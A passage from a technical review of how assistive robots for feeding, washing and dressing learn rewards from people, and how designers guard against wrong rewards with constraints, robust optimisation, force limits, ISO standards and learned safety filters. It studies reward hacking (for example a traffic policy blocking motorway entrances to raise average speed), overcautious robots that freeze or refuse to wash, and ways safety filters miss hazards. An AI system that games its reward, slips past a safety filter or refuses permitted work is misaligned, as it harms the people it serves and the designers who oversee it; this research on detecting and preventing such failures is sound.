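Adding tasks helped even without reasons, and reasons helped more when there were more tasks. When the robot received exact positions instead of images, the benefit was smaller and less consistent. With four tasks, reasons raised accuracy on picking from 71% to 77% but lowered it on pulling from 91% to 86%.

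A person would not have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, the model was 78% accurate on picking with swapped colours, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task without any reasons. Sixteen wordings of the same reason worked slightly better than one.

The looser version of the method requires only that the reason matter more than the rest. It did better when people might have several reasons for a choice. In one test, the background colour indicated which trajectory was better. When the colours were swapped, a standard model was 23% accurate on a pushing task, compared with 79% for the looser version and 71% for the stricter one.

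All of this took place in simulation, where a program generated both the choices and the reasons, and the reasons always referred to something that affected the reward. But people sometimes misjudge why they prefer something. A patient may say "that one was gentler" when the robot was only slower, and ReCouPLe would then push the reward towards the stated reason. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons real people give may be unreliable.

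### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

A person can also tell two explanations apart by changing the scene. Ngui and colleagues (October 2026) used this method to distinguish the laptop explanation from the cup explanation. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable.

The edits serve as feature traces. In the most reliable of the three models, the robot records its hand's position relative to each object. Moving the laptop 20 cm to the left then looks the same as moving the hand 20 cm to the right, so one network can learn from both kinds of trace. The original network for feature traces could not learn the feature properly from edits because its inputs described the scene too poorly.

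A person can also edit an object's properties in the virtual scene, for example by swapping a full cup for an empty one. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup, the researchers gave ordinary traces with an open cup and "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant, with a closed one. Two of their models learned to apply almost no penalty to the closed cup, but the same two tended to mark too wide an area around the laptop as off limits, so no model was best at everything.

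People can safely start a trace in a bad position in a virtual scene, which is hard to do with a real arm beside them. But the researchers have not yet studied whether people would naturally choose to move the robot or the scene. Moving objects is also less useful in close physical care. A person being dressed by a robot can't remove their shoulder from the scene, and there is no object to move when the robot presses too hard.

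### What each method asks of the person

Many people who need help with feeding or dressing can't do what these methods require. Some can't move a robot arm, and some can tell that a movement feels wrong but not which feature is responsible.

| Method | What the person does | If they can't move the arm | If they don't know which feature is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Guides the arm from where a feature is strong to where it is weak | They need a simulator, a remote control or a helper | They can't choose where to start |
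| Mehta and Losey's network | Demonstrates, corrects or picks between paths | They can still pick between paths | They can still show or pick better behaviour |
| Named feature with new demonstrations | Repeats the task with attention to that feature | They need a helper | The robot names it, if it has the feature and the diagnosis is right |
| Targeted questions | Picks one of two simulated motions | They can take part fully | As above |
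| Stated reasons | Picks a motion and says why | They can take part if they can communicate a reason | They may give a wrong or vague reason |
| Environment edits | Moves objects in a virtual scene | They need controls they can use | They may find it by trying different objects |

Targeted questions are the least demanding for the person, but they can only correct the weight of a feature the robot already has. The methods that can supply a missing feature mostly require the person to move something. The exception is Mehta and Losey's network, which can learn from choices alone, but in their simulations it did worse with six preferences than with two inputs of each kind. Someone who can only answer questions would probably have to answer many more of them, or accept a less accurate reward.

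A carer could give the demonstrations or traces instead. That should work for keeping a cup away from a laptop, which anyone can judge by looking. It would work poorly for how hard a washcloth presses, because the carer can't feel it. The two could divide the work, with the carer moving the arm and the person saying when the pressure becomes acceptable. The same division could help someone with limited reach. Mehta and Losey point out that a person who can't reach across a table will give demonstrations that all stop short, but can still compare two paths that go all the way. Their method doesn't yet detect which kind of input is biased.

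Someone may also be unable to say what is wrong because their words don't match anything the robot measures. If they say a movement feels rushed, they could mean that it is too fast, that it starts suddenly or that the spoon arrives before they have swallowed. Showing the person two simulated motions that differ only in speed would test the first explanation, but video can't convey how a movement feels on the skin. To convey that, the robot would have to make the movements gently on the person, within limits that don't depend on the reward being corrected.

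It is unknown how well these methods work for the people who need them most. Participants in the four studies with real people were mostly in their twenties, and none of the studies reports recruiting anyone with limited strength or movement.

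## Designing and optimising a reward that may be wrong

Even when people teach a robot carefully, its designer eventually has to let it optimise a reward that may be wrong. The designer can write the reward so that its errors do less harm, or have the robot allow for errors when it plans. In one study below, a robot with a hand-written reward touched people's hands, but researchers have tested the methods for handling uncertainty about the reward only in simulation.

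### What designers write down

Assistive Gym, the simulator behind the feeding and scratching experiments, adds a reward for progress on the task to a set of penalties for things people dislike. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, give these weights:

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fast movement of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force away from the place that needs help | 0.01 |
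| More than 10 N of force near that place | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 |
| Force from a garment on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

Each task uses only the penalties that apply to it. The designers supplied the baseline weights, and a real patient might rank the penalties differently.

A robot may not learn to avoid a behaviour even when the reward penalises it. In a task where the robot had to lift a person's arm back onto a bed, the policies often used the thin edge of the tool, which caused high pressure and a large negative reward. The best robot succeeded in 8% of trials. The reward correctly penalised this behaviour, so the fault lay in the optimisation. Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, later had eight people try the simulator's trained policies in virtual reality and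 found significant, unexpected shortcomings.

Later designs treat some preferences as ranges. *Assistax* (2025) rewards the robot for staying within a preferred range of force and of speed. For someone who wants firm scratching, this works better than a penalty that always favours less force. It also penalises every new contact after the first, to discourage poking. These preferences make up 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step.

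### When progress pays for force

In a weighted sum, enough progress on the task can make up for any amount of force. Suppose a hypothetical washing robot earns 1 point for each patch of skin it wipes and loses 0.05 points for each newton of peak force above 10 N. Each additional patch then makes up for 20 N of excess force.

| Way of washing | Patches wiped | Peak force | Reward at 0.05 per newton | Reward at 0.2 per newton |
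|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 10 | 8 N | 10.0 | **10.0** |
| Firm | 14 | 40 N | **12.5** | 8.0 |
| Hard | 16 | 100 N | 11.5 | −2.0 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per newton, the four extra patches are worth more than the penalty for the extra force, so the robot presses with 40 N. Raising the penalty to 0.2 makes gentle washing score higher, but only while a patch is worth 1 point. If the designer later doubles the value of a patch to speed up learning, firm washing again scores higher, with 22 points against 20.

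With a constraint, the robot instead wipes as many patches as it can while keeping the peak force at or below 10 N. Only gentle washing qualifies, however much a patch is worth. A common way to train such a robot is to maximise

task reward − λ·(force − limit)

and to raise λ for as long as the force exceeds the limit. The penalty weight is still there, but the algorithm adjusts it until the robot obeys the limit.

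Many constrained methods limit only an average, so a 10 N limit would allow nine contacts at 5 N and one at 55 N. The robot also has no reason to press more gently than the limit requires. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints, but a designer may find it easier to choose a maximum force than to decide how many patches a newton is worth.

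*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same trade-off in a real design. It trained a simulated arm to take small objects from an open palm, with a limit of 50 N on the force applied to the hand. The robot receives 500 points for reaching the object, plus a force term that has one formula below 50 N and another above it. Both formulas simplify to 50 − force, so each extra newton lowers the reward by the same amount above the limit as below it. The force term has a weight of 2 in the final design, so, counting only these two terms, the robot gains from contact at any force below 300 N.

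In practice the robot learned to be gentle, presumably because it could do so without giving up the 500 points. When the reward covered only reaching, the force exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding the force term cut this to 13%, and the final design, which also discouraged jerky movement and fast approaches, cut it to 0.2%. The final policy succeeded in about 87% of attempts, compared with 33% and 56% for two constrained methods. A constraint can therefore describe what a person wants more accurately and still be harder to optimise.

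Mulkana and colleagues then ran 360 handovers with 12 people, and the force on the hand stayed below 10 N. A separate controller capped the arm's kinetic energy throughout, so these trials don't show how gentle the robot would have been with the reward alone.

Designers can also combine penalties with hard limits. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to roll a simulated person over. Its reward penalises force with a weight of 5 and poor spinal alignment with a weight of 50. The method also clamps the force at 200 N vertically and 300 N horizontally, so the policy cannot exceed these limits even if more force would increase progress.

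### The written reward as evidence

Even a carefully balanced reward covers only the situations its designer thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training situations:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ)

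Here φ is the list of feature totals for the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the person is now choosing between rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β·w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written.

In one example, a reward for washing an arm has a weight of 1 on the share of the arm wiped and 0 on touching a wound dressing. Nobody wore a dressing during training, and the robot could only wipe the whole arm or leave it alone. The robot's prior gives equal probability to all six combinations of a true weight of +1 or −1 on wiping and −2, 0 or +2 on touching a dressing. A positive weight on touching might be right for a waterproof dressing that needs wiping too.

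At β = 3, a designer who wants the arm wiped writes a reward that leads to wiping 95% of the time, compared with 5% for a designer who doesn't. The written reward therefore raises the probability the robot assigns to wiping being good from 50% to 95%. The three possible weights on the dressing stay equally likely, because none of them would have changed what the robot did in training.

Now the robot meets a patient with a dressing. It can wash straight across the dressing, or go around it and wipe only 80% of the arm. The written reward favours going across, by 1.0 to 0.8. Under the six candidate rewards, the options score as follows:

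| Option | Average | Average of the worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash across the dressing | **0.91** | −1.16 | −3.0 |
| Wash around it | 0.72 | **0.42** | −0.8 |
| Leave the arm alone | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Maximising the average reward ignores the uncertainty about the dressing, because the weights of −2 and +2 cancel. Planning for the worst case keeps the robot away from the dressing, but the 5% chance that wiping is bad then stops it from washing the arm at all.

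That refusal depends on which outcome scores zero. Leaving the arm alone scores zero under every candidate, so it looks safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that rewards have meaning only relative to a reference point. They tried several, and the behaviour from training worked best in their tests. If we subtract each candidate's score for wiping the whole arm without touching a dressing from its other scores, the worst cases are −2 for going across, −0.2 for going around and −1 for leaving the arm alone, so the robot washes around the dressing.

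The experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" used a small grid world in which a robot trained on dirt and grass later encountered lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that planned for the worst case mostly avoided it. However, planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. For example, it might avoid a person's new washcloth even if it is better than the old one.

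The designer can also write a separate reward for each training situation instead of finding a single set of weights that works in all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these rewards into one estimate.

### How cautious the robot should be

Between the average and the worst case lies a compromise, which *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced for problems with a known model of how actions lead to outcomes. The robot maximises

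λ·(average reward) + (1 − λ)·(average over the worst cases)

The second average is called the *conditional value at risk*. In the washing example, if the designer uses the average of the worst 20%, the robot washes around the dressing. With the worst 5%, it does not wash the arm at all.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended this to continuous movement with a method called PG-BROIL. At each training step, PG-BROIL runs the current policy, scores the trajectories under every candidate reward, and gives more weight to the candidates under which the policy does worst. This takes more computation but no extra robot trials.

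In one of their simulated tasks, a robot heading for a goal could cut through a grey area whose effect on the reward was uncertain. Going through was worth +5 on average, but there was a 5% chance that it was worth −500 and a 5% chance of −40, so the worst 10% averaged −270. At a high λ the robot went straight through, while at a low λ it almost entirely avoided the area, took a longer path and earned less on average. At λ = 0, the most cautious setting, training became unstable and the policy did worse on both measures than at λ = 0.2.

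Caution can also improve performance when the robot would otherwise rely on a distractor. In another task, a robot learned from three comparisons that it should collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. The distractor was being in the white area inside the border.

| What the robot optimised | Pieces collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
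| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The most likely reward gave some credit for staying in the white area, and Javed and colleagues suspect that the robot simply stayed there. Many other candidate rewards penalised staying there, so a cautious robot had to collect rubbish to do well under all of them. However, the table shows PG-BROIL at its best value of λ, and a designer would need the true reward to pick λ this way.

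The task closest to physical assistance was a version of Reacher. No demonstration entered a certain region, so the inferred weight on that region ranged from −1 to +1. When the target or the arm later moved so that the region lay between them, a robot trained with PG-BROIL spent an average of 1.7 steps there, compared with 13.5 for one that optimised the average reward. Both robots spent about the same time at the target.

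### Finding disagreements before deployment

A cautious robot avoids the dressing without ever learning whether it should. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same uncertainty to decide what to show the designer during development. Their method works in a loop:

1. The designer writes a reward for some situations.
2. The robot works out which true rewards could explain that choice.
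3. It searches a large set of simulated situations for the one that should reduce its uncertainty most.
4. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward.

The washing robot would learn nothing about the weight on dressings from more beds without a dressing. On a bed with one, the candidate weights would favour different paths. If the designer reliably picks the better path, that choice separates a weight of −2 from the other two candidates and provides 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the correct weight.

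He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car changing lanes, with six features. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than picking situations at random or picking the most crowded ones. They also asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over video calls. With the experts' final rewards, the car broke fewer of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, when the method had chosen the situations.

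The useful situations often did not look hard. On a road with only two other cars, one reward led the car to crash. In other scenes the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for broken rules would not have found them. For a feeding robot, the equivalent might be a patient turning their head slightly, which a checklist would not count as difficult.

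The approach needs a simulator that contains the situations that matter. If no simulated patient wears a dressing, the method can't propose a situation in which a patient does. The method is also slow, since each round requires planning for every candidate reward in every candidate situation.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer may already have a policy that works acceptably, such as a slow washing routine tested on a manikin. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that this trusted policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a reward earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

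In their traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed went with shorter journeys under ordinary driving. A policy that optimised average speed made the cars it controlled block the motorway entrances, so traffic on the motorway sped up while everyone on the slip roads waited.

Their penalty rests on a bound. Measure each gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of the reward under that policy, and let r be the correlation. Then

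true gain ≥ (1/r)·[learned gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

χ² = Σ p(x)²/p0(x) − 1

where p0(x) and p(x) are the shares of time that the trusted and new policies spend in each combination of state and action x.

Suppose r = 0.9 and the learned reward rises by 0.5. The trusted policy has the spoon behind the patient's head 0.01% of the time, the new policy has it there 1% of the time, and the relative frequencies of all other states stay the same. Then χ² is 0.98, and the true reward must rise by at least 0.076. If the new policy has the spoon there 2% of the time, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.41 under the bound. If the trusted policy never has the spoon there but the new one sometimes does, the bound gives no guarantee.

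Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons for this choice of penalty. First, the KL penalty behind the exponential reweighting formula grows only with the logarithm of p/p0, so it penalises behaviour that becomes 100 times as common only lightly. Second, penalties that compare actions one moment at a time don't capture changes that build up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually took blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better.

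| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Optimised without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

These results look much better than those of Tien and colleagues, whose similar penalty failed, perhaps because their reference data included random flailing. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which the designer of a washing robot can't do.

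*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead considers every reward that has correlation r with the learned one, and trains the policy against the worst of them. This leads to a slightly different objective:

r·(learned gain) − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − (learned gain)²)

In the spoon example at 1%, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.076 to 0.078. The benefit was clearer in the simulations, where the new policies did better than the earlier method's under the worst reward and about as well under the true reward.

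The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation, r, with the learned one. The researchers found no principled way to choose r, so they picked the value that gave the best worst-case result on each task, and these values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. The new policy must also stay within the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Some policies didn't, and the worst-case scores leave out the trajectories that went outside that range, which may be the ones that matter most for a robot near someone's face.

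### When no candidate contains the missing feature

Uncertainty over rewards seems useless if every candidate lacks the feature that matters. Suppose a sleeve hides the dressing, so the washing robot has no input that registers it. The six candidates are then reduced to two, and the robot is 95% confident that it should wipe the whole arm. Washing straight across now scores higher even on the average of the worst 20%, by 0.53 to 0.42. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

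"Inverse Reward Design" partly answers this objection, because the feature needs no name as long as the sensors react to it. In a harder version of the paper's experiment, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements that followed a different pattern on lava. Rewards that fitted the training data equally well gave very different scores to those measurements, so the robot steered away from the lava. This worked much less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to force lava into one of those categories. A robot that labels everything it touches as "skin" or "cloth" could lose the same information.

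*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of rewards the designer can choose from, so the possible true rewards can include features the designer left out. For example, a designer who scores only wiping could let the robot consider temperature and skin colour as well. But every added feature gives a cautious robot another reason to do nothing, so adding features helps only up to a point.

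He and Dragan's method relies on the designer to spot features missing from the reward. If the designer watches a simulated failure and realises that the reward needs a new feature, they can add it, and the method reinterprets all the earlier rewards with that feature included. This helps with a dressing that is visible in the simulation, but not with a problem that the simulator leaves out.

Staying close to a trusted policy is in principle the best response, because the bound does not depend on features. It applies even if the true reward depends on something the designer never thought of, provided the correlation holds. The robust method's results are consistent with this. When the researchers scored policies on features absent from training, the general version lost almost no performance, while the performance of a version limited to weighted sums of known features declined.

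However, the bound assumes that the true reward depends only on the recorded states and actions. If a washing robot records positions but not force, a policy that presses harder along the same path can look identical to the trusted one. The penalty would then be close to zero, even though the robot could hurt someone.

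## Force limits and safety filters outside the reward

A designer can also limit the harm from a wrong reward by using a controller that yields on contact, capping speed or force, or adding a separate program that overrides dangerous actions. None of these uses the learned reward, so an error in the reward does not automatically disable them.

### Springs and speed limits

A stiff position controller pushes harder and harder until the arm reaches its target. *Impedance control* instead makes the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to the target:

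force = K·(target position − actual position) − D·velocity

K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the damping. Suppose a wrong reward makes the robot aim a washcloth at a point 5 cm below the surface of someone's arm. Once the robot has stopped moving, it presses with 100 N if K is 2,000 N/m, but only 10 N if K is 200 N/m.

The force still grows with the error, so a target 30 cm too deep would produce 60 N even with the softer spring. Designers therefore also cap the force or the distance between the arm and its target. A softer spring also holds the arm's position less precisely. At 200 N/m, 200 g of unexpected weight makes the arm sag by about a centimetre, which matters when it is holding a full spoon near someone's mouth.

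A soft spring does little at the start of a collision, because the arm's mass is already moving. If all the energy of the motion goes into compressing the body at the point of contact, the peak force is

F = v·√(m·k)

where v is the speed, m is the effective mass of the two colliding bodies and k is the stiffness of the contact. With an effective mass of 2 kg and a contact stiffness of 75,000 N/m, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s hits with about 97 N. At 0.1 m/s the force is about 39 N. The energy cap in the handover trials by Mulkana and colleagues was a protection of this kind.

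A force cap limits what a bad reward can do, but it doesn't improve the reward. If the learned reward favours pressing harder, the robot will press as hard as the cap allows on every stroke. The designer therefore has to set the cap at a force that is acceptable every time, which may be much lower than one that is tolerable in a rare accident.

### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standards for industrial robots in 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (ISO 10218-1, 2025) covers the robot as an incomplete machine, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) covers the robot once installed for a particular job.

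Limits on contact between people and industrial robots come from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), which ISO now lists as due for revision. OEM Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed the requirements of ISO/TS 15066.

The 2016 specification limits both force and pressure. These are some of its values for sustained contact, such as pressing or clamping:

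| Body region | Force | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Upper arm | 150 N | 190–220 N/cm² |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

For brief impacts, the specification doubles the limits for most body regions, but not for the face or skull. The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of earlier research. A designer would need to check all these values against the 2025 text.

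The industrial standards do not apply to most of the robots in this field. Part 1 excludes healthcare robots, service robots, consumer products and aids for people with physical impairments. Part 2 excludes medical uses and "healthcare of a person" (ISO, 2025). The 2016 specification doesn't apply to non-industrial robots either, although ISO notes that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

The closest standard for a feeding or dressing robot is ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, will replace the 2014 edition. *Robotics*, from the German standards body DIN, shows that the 2014 edition covered "personal care robots", while the new title refers to "service robots". The new edition considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots but excludes medical applications. A feeding robot sold as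 a medical device would therefore fall outside all of these standards and come under the rules for medical devices.

### What a permitted force can still do

Under the 2016 specification, designers are to prevent contact with the face and eyes wherever reasonably practicable. A robot that feeds someone has to touch their mouth, a few centimetres from their eyes. A spoon edge pressing with 5 N on 0.1 cm² exerts a pressure of 50 N/cm². That is within the force and pressure limits for the face, but the pressure limit comes from measurements on the jaw muscle, so it doesn't establish what an open eye can withstand.

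A force cap can also allow high pressure. The same 5 N applied through a fork tip with an area of one square millimetre produces 500 N/cm², more than four times the pressure limit for the face. Force estimates from the arm's joints can't distinguish the two cases without information about what is touching the person and over what area.

Other harms depend on the person or build up over time. Someone with fragile skin or a pressure sore may be hurt by a force that 100 healthy adults found painless. Scratching the same spot a hundred times can break the skin even if every stroke is gentle. Hot coffee can also burn someone without the robot touching them.

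A designer could set a lower force limit near the eyes than on the shoulder, or forbid a scratching robot from going over the same place too often. But these rules depend on where the eyes are and what the robot has already done, so the designer again has to choose and measure features.

### One step of a safety filter

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out. The usual mathematical approach, called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, needs a precise description of the scene and equations for how it changes. Nobody has good equations for sweets sliding out of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore had the robot learn both from recordings. One step of their filter works like this:

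1. A network compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a list of numbers z, the *latent state*.
2. The robot's ordinary policy, or a person operating it remotely, proposes an action.
3. A *world model*, which is a network trained to predict what happens next, predicts the latent state z′ that would follow.
4. A safety value V scores that predicted state.
5. The robot carries out the proposed action if V is high enough. Otherwise it carries out the action that a separate safety policy recommends.

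In symbols:

action = proposed action, if V(z′) > ε

action = safety policy's action, otherwise

In theory ε could be zero, but the researchers used 0.3 on the real robot to leave a margin for errors.

The safety value has to account for failures that have not happened yet. If someone yanks up the bottom of an open bag, the sweets may be certain to fall out even though none has fallen so far. The value is therefore defined as

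V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the highest expected V(z′) that any action can achieve}

A classifier ℓ assigns a positive number to states that look safe now and a negative number to failures. The second term evaluates future states, assuming the robot takes the best available actions from now on.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot is swinging a cup of coffee too fast. The proposed action leads to a state where nothing has spilled yet, with ℓ = 0.7. But even the best braking from there ends in a spill with ℓ = −0.2, so V is −0.2 and the filter overrides the action. A slower movement leads to a state where ℓ stays at or above 0.5 under the best control, so the filter allows it. The filter looked ahead in this way in one of the simulations, where it detected at step 14 that two blocks would fall. The classifier alone detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks were already down.

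### Results with blocks and sweets

In that simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The ordinary policy's reward already penalized toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues compared this policy with their filter and with SQRL, a filter that blocks actions whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a chosen threshold. Each version had 50 attempts.

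| Version | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Their filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

A real arm then picked up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers deliberately trained one policy on demonstrations in which they had sealed the bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and in 26.4% with it. In three of the four remaining failures, only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag properly, and it stopped a remote operator from jerking the bag upwards.

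This is a large improvement, but failing in four of 15 attempts would be unacceptable if each failure injured someone. The filter also needed examples of what to prevent. Of the 1,300 recordings used to train its world model, 150 were demonstrations of spilling. Researchers can record these because spilling Skittles is harmless, but they cannot collect 150 recordings of a robot hurting a patient.

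The filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours but did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Those bags were stiffer, and the researchers suspect that the world model could not predict how they would move. A filter that had learned only from people who move easily might have the same problem with a patient who has stiff joints.

### When the filter lacks a feature

A learned filter can fail in many of the same ways as a learned reward. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed in 85% of trials with only the ordinary camera.

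The ordinary camera's weakness was easy to miss, because a simple classifier using its images labelled 87% of test cases correctly. The researchers also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each camera removed:

share removed = [H(label) − H(label given the image)] / H(label)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ordinary camera reduced it by 22% and the infrared camera by 80%. The percentage reduction corrects for one label being much more common than the other, which can make accuracy look misleadingly good.

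In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. The camera showed a spill only after it had happened. The camera-only model had predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake only once.

Adding the missing sensor during training helped even when the finished robot had only an ordinary camera, though it also made the robot more cautious. This approach may work for a hot pan, where the time spent on the hotplate gives some clue to its temperature, but pressure under a sleeve may leave no such clue.

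The filter can also be wrong about unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model trained without examples of a simulated vehicle entering a dangerous area. The model predicted that a vehicle there would jump back to safety, so the filter did not intervene. Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one on data from a simulated car that never turned right, and it classified positions as inescapable if the only way out was a right turn.

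*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a safety filter that checks the world model while the robot works. The filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow, builds a set of states that are plausible given the recent errors, and acts on the lowest safety value in that set. This should help with a stiff candy bag, because the bag visibly moves differently from the prediction. It seems less likely to help with the hot wax, because a model that leaves out temperature can still predict every image correctly.

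If the latent state leaves something out, a safe scene and a dangerous one may have the same latent state, so the filter must allow both or block both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of adding safety labels to such a system. A separate network trained only on those labels confused safe and unsafe states least often. Its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

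That result supports keeping the filter's perception separate from the robot's planning, but a separate network doesn't help if both use the same inadequate camera. A filter that doesn't use the reward can still miss the same hazards as the reward model. For a washing robot, a simple force sensor with a fixed limit may be a better backup than another network that uses the same images.

### Training a robot not to move

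Yin and colleagues tried to build the protection into the robot's policy instead. They took real recordings of robot arms and used an image editor to make the scenes dangerous, for example by putting a knife in the gripper and a human hand where the robot would set the knife down. They then used a video generator to show the harm taking place. Two of the six categories of harm covered direct injury to a hand or a person, and the other four covered fire, electricity, water and falling objects. Reviewers discarded clips that were implausible or ambiguous.

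The training data contained 6,000 harmful clips and 6,000 ordinary recordings. For each harmful clip, the researchers replaced the robot's action with no movement. They then fine-tuned a robot model called WoG and tested it on 1,200 new harmful scenes. They counted a response as unsafe if any of six movement values exceeded 0.01 at any moment.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe responses** | | |
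| All categories | 98.9% | 9.7% |
| Danger to a hand | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| Danger to a whole person | 100% | 8.5% |
| Falling objects | 99.5% | 18.0% |
| **Score on ordinary simulated tasks** | | |
| Google robot, matched images | 73.7% | 64.1% |
| Google robot, varied scenes | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| WidowX robot | 46.9% | 43.8% |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different results for ordinary tasks, including a small rise to 49.0% for the WidowX robot. Success rates on individual tasks changed more than the averages. On the Google robot with matched images, the rate fell from 92.7% to 74.7% for picking up a drinks can and rose from 50.9% to 63.0% for drawers.

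The safety test gave each model one image and an instruction and examined the action it proposed, but no robot carried out the action. Ten of the 13 models tested had an unsafe rate of 100%. However, the test would also have counted pulling the knife away from the hand as unsafe, and a model that never proposed a movement would have scored perfectly.

The harmful scenes came from image and video generators, while the safe ones were real recordings, so WoG could have learned to stop when an image looked artificial. Testing it on edited scenes that contain no danger would show whether it had.

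Stopping is a poor general rule for physical care, even if the model learned to recognise danger. A feeding robot can't feed anyone if it freezes whenever a utensil comes near a person. Yin and colleagues plan to collect examples in which the robot resolves the danger instead of just stopping.

### What a filter hides from the reward

Protections can also make the learned reward worse. If people only see motions that passed a filter, their feedback contains no evidence about the motions it blocked.

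For example, if a filter blocks all scratching above 10 N, a reward that keeps rising with force may fit every answer, and asking more questions about permitted motions won't correct it.

A filter may also hold a feature constant. If it always keeps the spoon exactly 20 cm from the person's eyes until the last moment, the motions that people compare will hardly differ in that distance. In the model that Merker and colleagues use for targeted questions, two motions that match on the features a person is attending to provide "no information at all". Tian and colleagues describe a similar bias in reward models trained on datasets from which developers had removed failures. Neither study tested a safety filter, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

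While the filter works, the person may never notice an error in the reward, but that error can make the filter's misses more frequent. Suppose the filter misses 5% of dangerous actions. If the policy proposes a dangerous action in one of every 1,000 steps, one gets through every 20,000 steps on average. If the reward favours what the filter blocks, and the policy proposes it in half of all steps, the same filter lets one through every 40 steps.

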